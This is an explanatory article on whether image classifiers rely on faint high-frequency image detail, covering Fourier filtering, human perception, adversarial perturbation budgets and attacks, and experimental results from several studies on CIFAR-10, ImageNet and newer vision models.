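# Do image classifiers use high-frequency detail that people cannot see, and is this why adversarial perturbations work?

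## What are the high-frequency components of an image, and in what sense can people not see them?

The high-frequency components of an image are the parts where brightness changes over a short distance, such as the grain of fur, the weave of cloth and the sharp edges of objects. The low-frequency components are the broad patches of light and dark. Any digital image can be split exactly into the two, and a person who looks at the high-frequency part alone usually sees faint lines on grey, or nothing. But Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, found that neural networks could learn to name the objects in many photographs from this fine detail alone. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, proposed that networks' use of such detail helps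 to explain adversarial perturbations, the tiny computed changes that make a network misclassify an image. Both claims depend on what "high-frequency" and "imperceptible" mean, and neither term has a single fixed meaning.

Most of the classifiers in this research are convolutional neural networks, usually ResNets, a family numbered by depth (ResNet-18, ResNet-50). A convolutional network passes an image through a stack of layers. Each layer slides small grids of numbers, called kernels and often only three pixels by three, across its input. At every position it multiplies the kernel by the values underneath and adds up the products. A kernel with a positive column beside a negative one gives a large output at a vertical edge and zero on a flat area. Later layers do the same to the outputs of earlier ones, and the last layer produces a score for every class. Training starts with random numbers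 in the kernels and adjusts them gradually to lower the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answers are on labelled examples. The usual loss does not depend on whether people can see a pattern.

Most of the images come from two datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. The standard version of ImageNet has more than a million training photographs in 1,000 categories, and researchers normally shrink each photograph and cut out a square of 224 by 224 pixels before giving it to a network. More than a hundred of the categories are dog breeds, which makes ImageNet a poor test for ordinary people. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues therefore grouped part of ImageNet into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, so that people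 and networks could take the same test.

### Images as sums of waves

A greyscale image is a grid of brightness values. The two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites that grid as a sum of waves, each a pattern of smooth parallel stripes covering the whole image. A wave's spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles that fit into the image. A wave with 3 cycles across the width and 4 down the height has a frequency of √(3² + 4²) = 5 cycles per image.

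For an image *x* of *n* by *n* pixels, the transform in the form that Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, use is

$$z(k,l)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{a=0}^{n-1}\sum_{b=0}^{n-1}x(a,b)\,e^{-2\pi i(ka+lb)/n}$$

Each coefficient is the result of multiplying the image, pixel by pixel, by the wave with *k* cycles in one direction and *l* in the other, and summing the products. It is a complex number whose size gives the strength of that wave in the image and whose angle gives the position of the stripes. An image of *n*² pixels has *n*² coefficients, and the inverse transform rebuilds the image from them exactly. In a colour image, the red, green and blue channels each have their own set of coefficients.

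By convention, the zero-frequency coefficient, which records the average brightness, goes in the middle of the grid of coefficients (the spectrum), so distance from the middle is spatial frequency. Frequency has an upper limit because a cycle needs at least two pixels, one light and one dark. For a 32×32-pixel image, the limit is 16 cycles per image width along the grid's horizontal and vertical axes and about 22.6 along its diagonals. For a 224×224-pixel image, the limits are 112 and about 158.

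### Splitting an image at a cutoff radius

To divide an image into a low and a high part, one draws a circle of radius *r* around the middle of the spectrum. Wang and colleagues write the transform as F, the middle as (*c*<sub>i</sub>, *c*<sub>j</sub>) and ordinary straight-line distance as *d*, and define

$$z_l(i,j)=\begin{cases}z(i,j) & \text{if } d\big((i,j),(c_i,c_j)\big)\le r\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

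The remaining coefficients, with zeros inside the circle, form *z*<sub>h</sub>. The inverse transform turns each set back into a picture:

$$x_l=\mathcal{F}^{-1}(z_l),\qquad x_h=\mathcal{F}^{-1}(z_h),\qquad x=x_l+x_h$$

The last equation holds because the transform is linear. The split loses no information, since each frequency goes into either *x*<sub>l</sub> or *x*<sub>h</sub>. Low-pass filtering keeps *x*<sub>l</sub>, and high-pass filtering keeps *x*<sub>h</sub>.

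The number of coefficients below a circular frequency cutoff is the number of grid points inside the circle, and the rest are above the cutoff. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) lists these counts in its entry *Number of points of norm <= n^2 in square lattice*. A 32×32 image has 1,024 coefficients per channel, and a 224×224 image has 50,176.

| Cutoff radius *r* | Coefficients in the low part | Share of a 32-pixel image | Share of a 224-pixel image | Finest stripe cycle left, 32 pixels | Finest stripe cycle left, 224 pixels |
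|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 49 | 5% | 0.1% | 8 pixels | 56 pixels |
| 8 | 197 | 19% | 0.4% | 4 pixels | 28 pixels |
| 12 | 441 | 43% | 0.9% | 2.7 pixels | 18.7 pixels |

The same *r* therefore affects the two datasets very differently. At *r* = 12, a CIFAR-10 picture loses its finest detail but still looks much the same. An ImageNet photograph loses more than 99% of its coefficients, and keeping 43% of them, as *r* = 12 does for CIFAR-10, would take a radius of about 84. If a cat fills the same share of the frame in both datasets, 12 cycles across the cat describe it equally coarsely in each. Everything in a CIFAR-10 picture, including what a paper on CIFAR-10 calls its high-frequency component, would therefore sit near the bottom of an ImageNet photograph's frequency range. Findings about "high frequencies" in one dataset may not transfer to the other.

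A sharp cutoff also adds faint stripes beside edges. A crisp edge is a sum of many waves whose slopes line up at the edge and whose ripples cancel everywhere else. Removing the finest waves leaves the cancellation incomplete, so ripples appear parallel to the edge on both sides, spaced about one cycle of the finest remaining wave apart. Beside an ideal step, the first ripple overshoots by roughly 9% of the jump in brightness. The high-frequency part contains the same ripples with light and dark swapped, since the two parts must add up to the original. Jo and Bengio noticed such artefacts in their filtered CIFAR-10 images, mostly in the background, and judged by eye that the objects stayed recognisable. The ripples are unfamiliar to a network, so when its accuracy drops on filtered images, some of the drop may come from the ripples rather than the missing detail.

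Some studies use filters without a circular cutoff. Geirhos and colleagues blurred their images with a Gaussian filter, which weakens waves gradually as frequency rises, and made high-pass images by subtracting the blurred copy from the original. This avoids ripples but leaves no sharp boundary between low and high frequencies. Yin and colleagues kept a square block of coefficients. Their high-pass filter is centred on the highest frequency in the spectrum, so it keeps a wave only if it varies quickly both across and down the image. It therefore removes fine stripes that run exactly vertically or horizontally, as well as coarse ones. Shrinking an image and enlarging it again also acts as a low-pass filter. These differences make the numerical cutoffs in different papers hard to compare.

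### Why the high part is faint

Photographs do not spread their contrast evenly over the spectrum. The power of a wave is the square of its strength, and in natural images it falls roughly as the inverse square of frequency:

$$P(f)\propto \frac{1}{f^{2}}$$

Jo and Bengio give the exponent as 2 − η, where η is small and varies between types of image. Ignoring η, a wave of 12 cycles per image has on average 1/144 of the power and 1/12 of the strength of a wave of one cycle. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, studied six photographs of scenes in England and Greece without buildings or roads, and argued that images of natural scenes share consistent statistics to which the visual system may be adapted. Ruderman and Bialek, in *Statistics of Natural Images*, found that pictures taken in the woods are scale invariant, meaning that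 their statistics stay the same when one zooms in or out.

The power law is consistent with scale invariance because it gives every octave (doubling of frequency) about the same total power. Each time the frequency doubles, each wave has a quarter of the power, but the octave contains four times as many waves as the one before it. In a 32-pixel image that followed the law exactly, the 583 coefficients beyond *r* = 12, which are 57% of all the coefficients, would carry only about an eighth of the variance in brightness. Their contrast would be about a third of the whole picture's, which is faint but not invisible. A higher cutoff on a larger image leaves much less.

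Displaying *x*<sub>h</sub> takes some preparation. It lacks the coefficient for average brightness, so its values scatter around zero and about half of them are negative, which no screen can show. Geirhos and colleagues added back a mid-grey and left the contrast alone, and their most heavily filtered images faded towards a uniform grey. Yin and colleagues instead subtracted the mean of all pixels and divided by their standard deviation,

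$$X_{\text{norm}}=\frac{X-\bar{X}}{s_X}$$

which stretches a weak pattern to full contrast. An image with a standard deviation of 0.01 comes out a hundred times stronger. People need the experimenter to do this for them. A network can get the same effect from a large weight in its first layer, and this difference in equipment accounts for part of the apparent gap between human and machine vision.

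### What "imperceptible" can mean

The claim that people cannot see the high-frequency component may mean that it is too faint at normal contrast, that people can see it after rescaling but cannot tell what it shows, or that people see it clearly but do not use it to recognise objects. Each of these claims needs separate evidence.

There is good evidence that the high-frequency components are faint, at least when the filter is strong. Yin and colleagues describe the features in their filtered ImageNet images as "nearly invisible to humans" and had to normalise the pictures to print them. Wang and colleagues print eight CIFAR-10 examples, split at *r* = 12, in which the high-frequency part is barely visible and the low-frequency part looks almost the same as the original. Both groups relied on example images and did not test people.

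Whether a pattern is too faint to see also depends on viewing conditions. The eye responds to cycles per degree of visual angle, which change with viewing distance, and the contrast sensitivity function describes how little contrast a person needs to detect stripes of each frequency. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) consider a test that shows people images three degrees wide for 200 milliseconds. They calculate that human vision under those conditions acts roughly as a low-pass filter, close to a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels. On the test's 256-pixel images, this blur halves the strength of a wave at about 19 cycles per image. When people have more time to look, sensitivity peaks at a middle frequency instead. If a CIFAR-10 picture filled the same three degrees, its finest waves would be about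 7.5 cycles per degree. In the model Wolff and colleagues use, the optics of the eye pass some contrast up to about 87 cycles per degree, so the eye could resolve the whole picture. If people miss its high-frequency components, the reason is low contrast.

Whether people can recognise objects from the high-frequency part of an image is less settled, but the available data suggest that they can. Geirhos and colleagues showed six observers high-pass images for 200 milliseconds each, without rescaling, and asked them to choose among the 16 categories. The observers did clearly better than all three networks tested (VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152). This shows that people can identify objects from fine detail until the image becomes too faint. It does not show how much a network could learn from high frequencies, because these networks had trained only on ordinary photographs. Neither Wang's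 nor Yin's group tested how accurately people recognise objects in rescaled high-pass images at the cutoffs where the networks succeeded.

People can see some detail that they don't use to recognize objects, and *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) measured this directly. The researchers took greyscale ImageNet pictures at 20% contrast and added noise confined to one octave of frequency at a time. Fourteen people and 76 networks sorted the pictures into 16 categories, and the researchers found how much noise in each band brought accuracy down to 50%. If noise in a band does little harm, the viewer was not depending on that band. People depended on a band one octave wide, while the networks' bands ranged from 2.3 to 6 octaves. Noise above and below the human band reduced the networks' accuracy, but people tolerated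 it.

The human band does not fit a simple account in which people rely on low frequencies. It typically centres on 28 to 56 cycles per image, which is a quarter to a half of the 112-cycle limit of a 224-pixel photograph and higher than any frequency a CIFAR-10 picture can contain. Splitting an ImageNet photograph at *r* = 12 puts the frequencies that people rely on most in the "high" part. These results should be read with some caution, because participants worked online with unlimited time and at uncontrolled viewing distances, and Subramanian and colleagues point out that masking with noise and filtering the image give different results in people. Still, the study supports the narrower claim that people ignore the finest detail of a large photograph and also its coarsest shading.

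In their theory, Wang and colleagues assume the strong version (A1), that people perceive only *x*<sub>l</sub> while a network perceives both *x*<sub>l</sub> and *x*<sub>h</sub>. This is an idealisation. The waves that make up a sharp edge get weaker as frequency rises but never disappear, so any cutoff removes part of every outline, and people see the loss as blur. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem for object detection, where the low-frequency photographs from a split at *r* = 128 tended to be blurry and some objects in them might not be clear to a person either.

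The mathematical argument, however, requires a weaker assumption than A1: that people give *x*<sub>l</sub> the same label as *x*, whatever else they notice. This is believable for CIFAR-10 at *r* = 12, and Jo and Bengio chose *r* = 11 for the same dataset because the objects remained recognisable. It is much harder to believe at *r* = 4, which leaves 49 coefficients per channel. The credibility of a claim that a network uses information people cannot see therefore depends on the cutoff.

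### Adversarial perturbations and their budget

Adversarial perturbations are also commonly called "imperceptible", which in this context nearly always means faint. An attacker computes a small change to a correctly classified image that makes the network misclassify it. A perturbation budget, epsilon (ε), limits the size of the change, usually by capping how much any single pixel value may change. Pixel values in an ordinary image file run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8, about 3% of the range. Some studies instead limit the straight-line length of the whole change, and the two kinds of budget are not interchangeable.

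The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, is the quickest of the common attacks. During training one computes how the loss changes with each of the network's weights; the attacker computes how it changes with each pixel, and then moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x'=x+\epsilon\cdot\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, l(f(x;\theta),y)\big)$$

Here *f* is the network, θ its weights, *y* the correct label and *l* the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind, recomputing the gradient after each one and moving the image back within the budget if it has left it. PGD is slower than FGSM and much stronger. A ResNet-18 that Wang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 in 2019 classified 85.6% of clean test images correctly. With a budget of 0.03 (roughly 8/255), FGSM reduced its accuracy to 10.7% and PGD reduced it to 0.3%.

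Robust accuracy is accuracy under the worst change that the budget allows. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, where α is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\ \min_{x':\,d(x',x)\le\epsilon}\ \alpha\big(f(x';\theta),y\big)$$

Nobody can check every permitted change to an image, so researchers report a classifier's accuracy under a particular attack. This figure is an upper bound on its accuracy against all permitted changes, because a better attack might find errors that this one missed.

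Adversarial training is the best-known defence. Throughout training, an attack, usually PGD, perturbs the training images, and the network learns to label them correctly anyway. When Wang and colleagues trained their network this way with a budget of 8/255, it kept 40.3% accuracy under PGD, and its accuracy on clean images fell to 70.7%.

None of these definitions involves frequency. A shift of 8 steps per pixel can be a fine checkerboard or a gradual shading from one side of the image to the other, and both fit the same budget.

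## How much accuracy comes from high frequencies?

Estimates of how much accuracy comes from high frequencies range from about two percentage points to more than fifty. In these experiments, researchers filter images and count how many a network still classifies correctly. Some filter only the test images and others filter the training images too, and the two designs measure different things.

Let *A*(*s* → *t*) be the accuracy of a network that trained on version *s* of a dataset and then classifies version *t* of the test images. A version can be the whole images, their low-frequency components or their high-frequency components. The experiments estimate three quantities:

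$$\begin{aligned}\text{information}&=A(\text{high}\to\text{high})\\ \text{added value}&=A(\text{whole}\to\text{whole})-A(\text{low}\to\text{low})\\ \text{dependence}&=A(\text{whole}\to\text{whole})-A(\text{whole}\to\text{low})\end{aligned}$$

Information is how accurately a network can classify images using only the high-frequency band, compared with guessing. Added value is how much accuracy the band contributes when a network can also learn from all the other frequencies. Dependence is how much accuracy an ordinary network loses when tested on images without the band. Researchers usually use dependence to estimate reliance, though it tends to overestimate it.

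The three quantities can differ widely. Suppose every picture of a ship contained both a ship's outline and a faint pattern of fine stripes, and no other picture contained either. The high band would contain a lot of information, because the stripes alone would identify the ship. Its added value would be zero, because a network without the stripes could learn the outline. A network's dependence on the band could range from zero to total, according to which cue it had learned.

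### Training and testing on one band

In 2019, Yin and colleagues measured how much information different frequencies carry by training and testing networks on severely filtered ImageNet images. The networks picked the right category out of 1,000 for about 50% of test images when given only high-frequency detail, and for over 30% when given images so blurred that only blobs of colour remained. Guessing would score 0.1%, and the group's ordinary ResNet-50 scored 76.2% on unfiltered images.

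We can't rank the bands from these two figures, because each comes from one extreme filter and the filters' strengths can't be compared on a common scale. Across the range of filters that the group tried, accuracy fell much faster as they removed low frequencies than as they removed high ones. The 50% figure also doesn't show that the networks used features foreign to human vision. A high-pass filter keeps a thin trace of a dog's outline along with the texture of its fur, and we can't tell from accuracy alone which of the two the network used.

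In at least one task, high frequencies gave higher accuracy than low ones. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, trained networks to tell which of three huge collections of web images a picture came from. They used ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network of a newer design than ResNet, and a million training images from each collection. It reached 82.0% accuracy on whole colour images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. On greyscale images split at *r* = 40, it reached 79.2% with the high frequencies and 70.4% with the low ones. Each band alone came close to the score for the whole image, so much of the information that identifies a collection must be in both.

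One possible explanation is that the high band contained traces of file compression, which differ between collections. To test this, Zeng and colleagues passed the images through a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds it, which should suppress such traces. Accuracy fell only to 77.4%. It was 71.0% when a classical edge detector reduced the images to their outlines. Outlines may therefore account for much of what the high band holds, at least for this task. The balance between bands could easily differ when the task is to recognise objects rather than collections.

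In 2019, Wang and colleagues got a result on CIFAR-10 that seems to contradict Yin's. They trained a ResNet-18 on only one component of each image, rescaled to the normal pixel range, then tested it on whole images. Their ordinary network scored 85.6%, while guessing among the ten classes gives 10%.

| Cutoff radius *r* | Accuracy on whole images after training on the low part | Accuracy on whole images after training on the high part |
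|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

From *r* = 8 upwards, a network trained on fine detail did about as well as guessing. But the right-hand column is *A*(high → whole), while Yin's figure is *A*(high → high). Yin's networks were tested on the same kind of image they were trained on, whereas Wang's test images also contained a low-frequency component, several times stronger than the detail, that the network had never seen and so had not learned to ignore. Rescaling the training images added to the mismatch, because it made their detail stronger than the detail in a whole image. A network could therefore fail this test even if it could read the label perfectly from fine detail alone.

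The network classified 94% to 99% of its high-frequency training images correctly. This is weak evidence that high frequencies contain useful information, because networks of this size can also memorise images with randomly shuffled labels. Accuracy on high-frequency test images would show whether the network had learned more than its training examples, but the table doesn't include it.

The table measures whether a rule learned from one frequency band carries over to ordinary pictures. Wang and colleagues concluded that low-frequency patterns carry over better, and suggested this as a reason why networks learn them first. The comparison is somewhat uneven, though, because ordinary pictures add only a faint signal to the low-frequency images used in training but a very strong one to the high-frequency images.

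*Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent measurement of information, covering four large pretrained image encoders. These networks turn a picture into a list of numbers without naming a class. All are vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and combine information across all of them, instead of sliding small kernels over the picture. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone. CLIP and SigLIP learned to match images with captions.

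The researchers removed every frequency below 32 cycles per image. These frequencies account for only about 6% of the coefficients in a 224-pixel picture, but they include the strongest. Without changing the encoders, the researchers trained a linear classifier on each encoder's output for 16 filtered images per class, then tested it on other filtered images. They averaged the scores over 11 datasets, including ImageNet and sets of aircraft, flowers, textures and satellite photographs.

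| Encoder | Accuracy from high frequencies | Share of its accuracy on whole images |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 56.1% | 65% |
| DINOv2 | 49.5% | 60% |
| SigLIP | 44.7% | 54% |
| CLIP | 36.7% | 49% |

These figures probably understate the information in the band, because the encoders were trained on ordinary images and only the last linear step could adapt to filtered ones. Even so, DINOv3 kept nearly two thirds of its accuracy. Bensaid and colleagues conclude that the encoders trained on captions carry less fine detail. They point out that adding DINOv3's output to SigLIP's helped most with telling aircraft models apart, raising accuracy by 12.3 points on average. This is plausible, since captions rarely include the details that distinguish two airliners, but the encoders also differ in their training data, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of captions.

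### What retraining can recover

A classifier may lose little accuracy without a frequency band, even if that band alone holds enough information to classify half of ImageNet. In 2017, Jo and Bengio measured added value and dependence in the same experiment and found that the two differed greatly. They trained a 200-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 in four ways: on whole images, on images low-pass filtered at *r* = 11, on images with a random mask, and on all three kinds together. The low-pass filter keeps 377 of the 1,024 coefficients in each colour channel. The random mask deletes about 10% of the coefficients, both high- and low-frequency, and uses the same selection for every image. The table gives the test error rates.

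| Trained on | Whole images | Low-pass images | Randomly masked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole images | 5.22% | 23.37% | 11.26% |
| Low-pass images | 6.35% | 7.07% | 17.09% |
| Randomly masked images | 6.47% | 34.19% | 5.90% |
| All three | 5.37% | 7.25% | 6.30% |

Removing high frequencies from the test images raised the error of a network trained on whole images from 5.22% to 23.37%, so about 18 points of its accuracy depended on those frequencies. A network trained on filtered images misclassified only 7.07% of them, so the removed frequencies added less than 2 points of accuracy beyond what a network could learn from the rest of the image. The filtered images therefore still contained nearly all the information needed to classify them, even though the first network often misclassified them.

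Depth made little difference. In a 92-layer version, dependence was 20.2 points and added value 2.4.

The gap was narrower on SVHN, a dataset of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. There the researchers used a much harsher filter, *r* = 4.25, which keeps only 61 coefficients. Filtering the test images raised the 200-layer network's error from 1.88% to 8.31%, and retraining lowered it to 4.90%. Dependence was therefore 6.4 points and added value 3.0. Retraining recovered only about half of the loss, presumably because such a strong filter destroys information that training cannot replace.

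Jo and Bengio took the results as evidence that networks learn superficial statistics of their training images instead of abstract concepts. The CIFAR-10 figures show that a network can become tuned to the spectrum of its training images, but the claim that it lacks abstract concepts goes further. The network trained on low-pass images had an error rate of only 6.35% on unfiltered ones, while the network trained on unfiltered images did badly on low-pass ones. If both had learned only the statistics of their own training sets, we would expect both to do badly on the other kind of image.

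High frequencies also added little accuracy on ImageNet, at least in the one direct measurement from that period. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks with a low-pass filter on the input. On CIFAR-10, the filter kept a block of 15 by 15 coefficients, which allows up to 7 cycles in each direction, and accuracy fell from 96.3% to 92.4%. On ImageNet, it kept a block of 45 by 45, which allows up to 22 cycles in each direction. This removed 96% of the coefficients and lowered accuracy by 5.4 points, from 76.2% to 70.8%.

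Losing a few percentage points of accuracy can still matter. The error rate on CIFAR-10 roughly doubled, from 3.7% to 7.7%, so for images that are hard for an ordinary network to classify, its answer often depends on the fine detail.

In the same study, networks with high-pass front ends scored 93.8% on CIFAR-10 and 75.0% on ImageNet. These scores can easily mislead, because they are almost no evidence of how much a network can do with fine detail. The filters kept 31 by 31 out of 32 by 32 frequency coefficients on CIFAR-10 and 223 by 223 out of 224 by 224 on ImageNet, so they removed only the average brightness and exactly horizontal or vertical stripes.

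### The problem of unfamiliar images

Subtracting added value from dependence gives

$$\text{dependence}-\text{added value}=A(\text{low}\to\text{low})-A(\text{whole}\to\text{low})$$

Retraining recovers 16.3 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, according to Jo and Bengio's figures. Some of this, though not necessarily all, surely reflects reliance on high frequencies. The network learned to use fine detail when it could have used something else, so it lost accuracy when that detail was removed.

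But removing high frequencies also makes an image unlike those the network was trained on. The filter adds ripples and leaves no sharp boundaries. A kernel that detects vertical edges may respond weakly to a blurred edge, even though the low frequencies still contain the edge's position, which is what matters for the shape of a truck. Later layers then receive weaker signals than they did in training, and accuracy falls even if the fine detail held no information about the label. A test that removes a frequency band from the images given to a network trained on unfiltered ones cannot separate this effect from reliance on that band, so it overstates reliance.

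Jo and Bengio's random mask gives a rough idea of how many errors could come from filtered images looking unfamiliar. The mask removes about a tenth of the coefficients from all over the spectrum. A network trained on whole images had an error rate of 5.22% on whole images and 11.26% on masked ones. A network trained on masked images had an error rate of 5.90% on them, so the loss of the coefficients accounts for only about 0.7 points. It seems unlikely that the first network relied heavily on an arbitrary tenth of the spectrum, so most of its six-point rise probably came from the unfamiliar look of the masked images. A low-pass filter that removes 63% of the coefficients could well cause more errors this way.

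Training on one type of filtered image did not help with another. The network trained with the random mask misclassified 34.19% of low-pass images, more than the network trained without any filtered images.

The results of mixed training suggest the same thing. The network trained on all three kinds of image had an error rate of 5.37% on whole images and 7.25% on low-pass ones. It was almost as accurate as the ordinary network on whole images, but filtering raised its error rate by under 2 percentage points, compared with 18 for the ordinary network. It may have learned to rely less on fine detail, or it may equally have learned to use fine detail when it was present and do without it otherwise. In the second case, it would still rely on fine detail just as much when classifying ordinary images. Jo and Bengio doubted that mixing in filtered images teaches a network more abstract concepts.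 They compared it to adversarial training, which protects a network against the attacks it was trained on but not against attacks in general.

Removing high frequencies at test time exaggerates a network's reliance on them, but testing an ordinary network on high frequencies alone understates it. In the second test, high accuracy would indicate reliance, but the images are unfamiliar to the network, which lowers its accuracy. The network may therefore fail on these images even if it makes heavy use of the same detail in ordinary photographs.

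### Images that only the high part gets right

Wang and colleagues printed eight CIFAR-10 images, each with its low-frequency and high-frequency parts. Their ordinary ResNet-18 classified every whole image and every barely visible high-frequency part correctly, but misclassified every low-frequency part. For these images, the high frequencies almost entirely determined the prediction.

The researchers selected the eight images because they showed this pattern. In a 2020 post on AIhub, Wang and colleagues reported that about 600 images show it. If all of these come from the 10,000-image test set, they make up about 6% of it. Some images would show the pattern by chance. A network that answered "ship" to every high-frequency picture would be right about a tenth of them, and it would also misclassify the low-pass versions of a few of those ships. We can't tell from the 600 alone how far the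 pattern exceeds chance, or how many images show the reverse pattern, with the low part right and the high part wrong.

The eight examples show that a network can misclassify the low-pass version of an image, which looks fine to a person, yet classify the high-pass version correctly. Unfamiliarity with filtered images could explain the error, but it doesn't explain the correct answer well. Wang and colleagues also tested whether any faint part of an image would give the same result. They split images by singular value decomposition, a standard way to remove noise that writes an image as a sum of simple patterns ordered by strength. When they used the weak patterns in place of the high frequencies, far fewer images behaved like the eight examples. They concluded that the network was using more than random noise.

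In the post, Wang also makes a more modest general claim than many who later cited the paper. The group argued that training gives a network no reason to use *only* low frequencies, so it may end up using a mixture of low and high ones. Wang wrote that they were not claiming that networks tend to capture high frequencies.

Results were similarly mixed for object detection, in which a network has to find and label every object in a picture. Wang and colleagues trained a standard detector on the COCO dataset and split the validation images into low- and high-frequency parts at *r* = 128. The detector's mean average precision, a score that combines finding objects with labelling them correctly, was 35.6% on whole images, 27.5% on the low-frequency part and 10.7% on the high-frequency part. Removing the high frequencies lowered the overall score by about 8 points, though some of that drop was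 to be expected from the blur. But in 1,684 of the 5,000 images, the detector did better on some objects without the high frequencies, and the researchers could see no reason for this in the pictures.

### Comparing many networks

The results from one ResNet-18 on one dataset may be unusual, and two surveys measured how much such results vary. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) tested 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in how they were trained. They filtered the ImageNet test images at four cutoffs, from 10% to 40% of the maximum frequency in each direction, and divided each network's accuracy on the filtered images by its accuracy on the unfiltered images. They averaged these ratios over the four cutoffs to give each network a low-frequency score and a high-frequency score.

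The standard ResNet-50 kept nearly two thirds of its accuracy on blurred images (a low-frequency score of 0.63) and almost none on high-pass images (a high-frequency score of 0.01). The high-pass images lacked the strong, low-frequency waves but still contained between 85% and 99% of the coefficients, depending on the cutoff.

Yin's group used the same architecture but trained it on filtered images, and its scores were much higher. A ResNet-50 trained on severely high-pass filtered images could classify about half of ImageNet, while the ordinary one got almost nothing from the high band alone. With a low-pass filter very close to the later survey's 20% cutoff, Yin's network kept 93% of its accuracy after retraining, while the ordinary network kept 63% on average over the four cutoffs. The filters do not match exactly, so these differences are approximate. They show on large photographs what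 Jo and Bengio had found on CIFAR-10, that a network trained on filtered images can be much more accurate on them than an ordinary network is.

Low-frequency scores varied widely with the training method, from 0.43 for a network first trained on unlabelled images with a method called SwAV to 0.84 for one trained on heavily distorted images with two combined techniques, DeepAugment and AugMix. The highest high-frequency score was 0.13, and the network that achieved it recognised only about a tenth of the images from the high band alone. The DeepAugment and AugMix network also had one of the best high-frequency scores, 0.09, so better accuracy on blurred images does not necessarily come with less use of fine detail.

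Gavrikov and Keuper also compared these scores with accuracy on other tests. Networks that could recognise a few images from high frequencies alone tended to do better on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on images with added noise or other damage, and on sketches and paintings. The gain levelled off quickly as scores rose. This is a correlation across 48 networks, so better training may have produced both the higher accuracy and the higher scores. They warn that the networks could be relying on peculiarities of the dataset, such as frequency shortcuts, but consider this less likely because the correlation appears on so many different test sets.

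A fixed cutoff also splits an image very unequally. Low frequencies carry most of the contrast, so a network might be expected to lose more accuracy when they are removed. In *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Abello, Hirata and Wang (2021) tried to make the comparison fairer by dividing the spectrum into rings with equal total energy and removing one ring at a time from the test images. They used five rings for 32-pixel images and ten for 160-pixel ones. A ring near the centre of the spectrum contains a few strong waves, and one further out contains many weak waves.

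They tested three families of convolutional networks (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on four datasets. The results depended mainly on the dataset:

- On CIFAR-10, the third and fourth of the five rings mattered more than the lower ones. On SVHN it was the second and third.
- On a version of ImageNet with nine groups of animals, and on VGGFace2, a collection of faces, the lower rings mattered most.

Changing the architecture affected the size of the accuracy losses but barely changed which rings mattered, and depth had hardly any effect. Abello and colleagues found no clear-cut evidence for or against a high-frequency bias, and thought "mid-frequency" would be a better name for what they saw. They suggested that the pattern comes more from the data than from the networks. Image size could explain much of it, since a frequency that counts as high in a CIFAR-10 picture is low in a large photograph.

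The researchers gave the rings equal energy, but they defined a wave's energy as its strength, where engineers normally use the square of its strength. How much the pixel values change when a ring is removed depends on the squares, so removing many weak waves changes the picture less than removing a few strong ones with the same total energy by the researchers' definition. When they divided the loss of accuracy by the squared change in the pixels, the result was higher for the middle and high rings than for the low ones on every dataset. For the same amount of change to the picture, networks are therefore more sensitive to losing fine detail than coarse shading, even where the coarse shading matters more in total.

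Even the mid-frequency description is disputed. *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification* describes the opposite bias, with networks exploiting high frequencies much less than low and middle ones. The disagreement is partly about words, because a network can use the high band little compared with the low band and still use more of it than a person would.

### Dependence in current models

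The surveys mostly covered convolutional networks from before 2022. More recent tests have used models that learn from both images and text. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) tests chatbot-style models that accept pictures, using Imagenette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet. It weakens one frequency band at a time and sets each filter's strength so that every filter changes the pixels by the same amount. This avoids the imbalance in the rings that Abello's group used.

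For two models from the same family, with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, accuracy fell most when the filter weakened the frequencies at which the model could detect the faintest patterns. Those frequencies were in the middle of the range, not at the top. The more sensitive model also lost more accuracy. The result fits the mid-frequency pattern from 2021, but it comes from two related models on an easy task, and the filtered images differed from the models' training images, as they would for any other network.

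Blurring can also change *which* images a model gets wrong, and a single accuracy figure doesn't capture this. Wolff and colleagues studied this effect in OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a large CLIP-type vision transformer, using test images that people had also classified. The images come from 17 experiments with distorted, stylised or sketched pictures. The researchers measured error consistency, which is 1 if a model and a person make mistakes on exactly the same images and 0 if their mistakes coincide no more often than expected by chance.

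Without any filter, the model's error consistency with people was 0.28. Blurring the test images, without retraining the model, raised it to 0.37. Shrinking them to 64 pixels and enlarging them again raised it to 0.35. The improvement appeared in most of the other models tested, and it was larger than earlier studies had achieved by training on blurred images. When the researchers used an optimisation procedure to set the strength of every frequency so that the model's errors best matched people's, the result also supported a low-pass filter.

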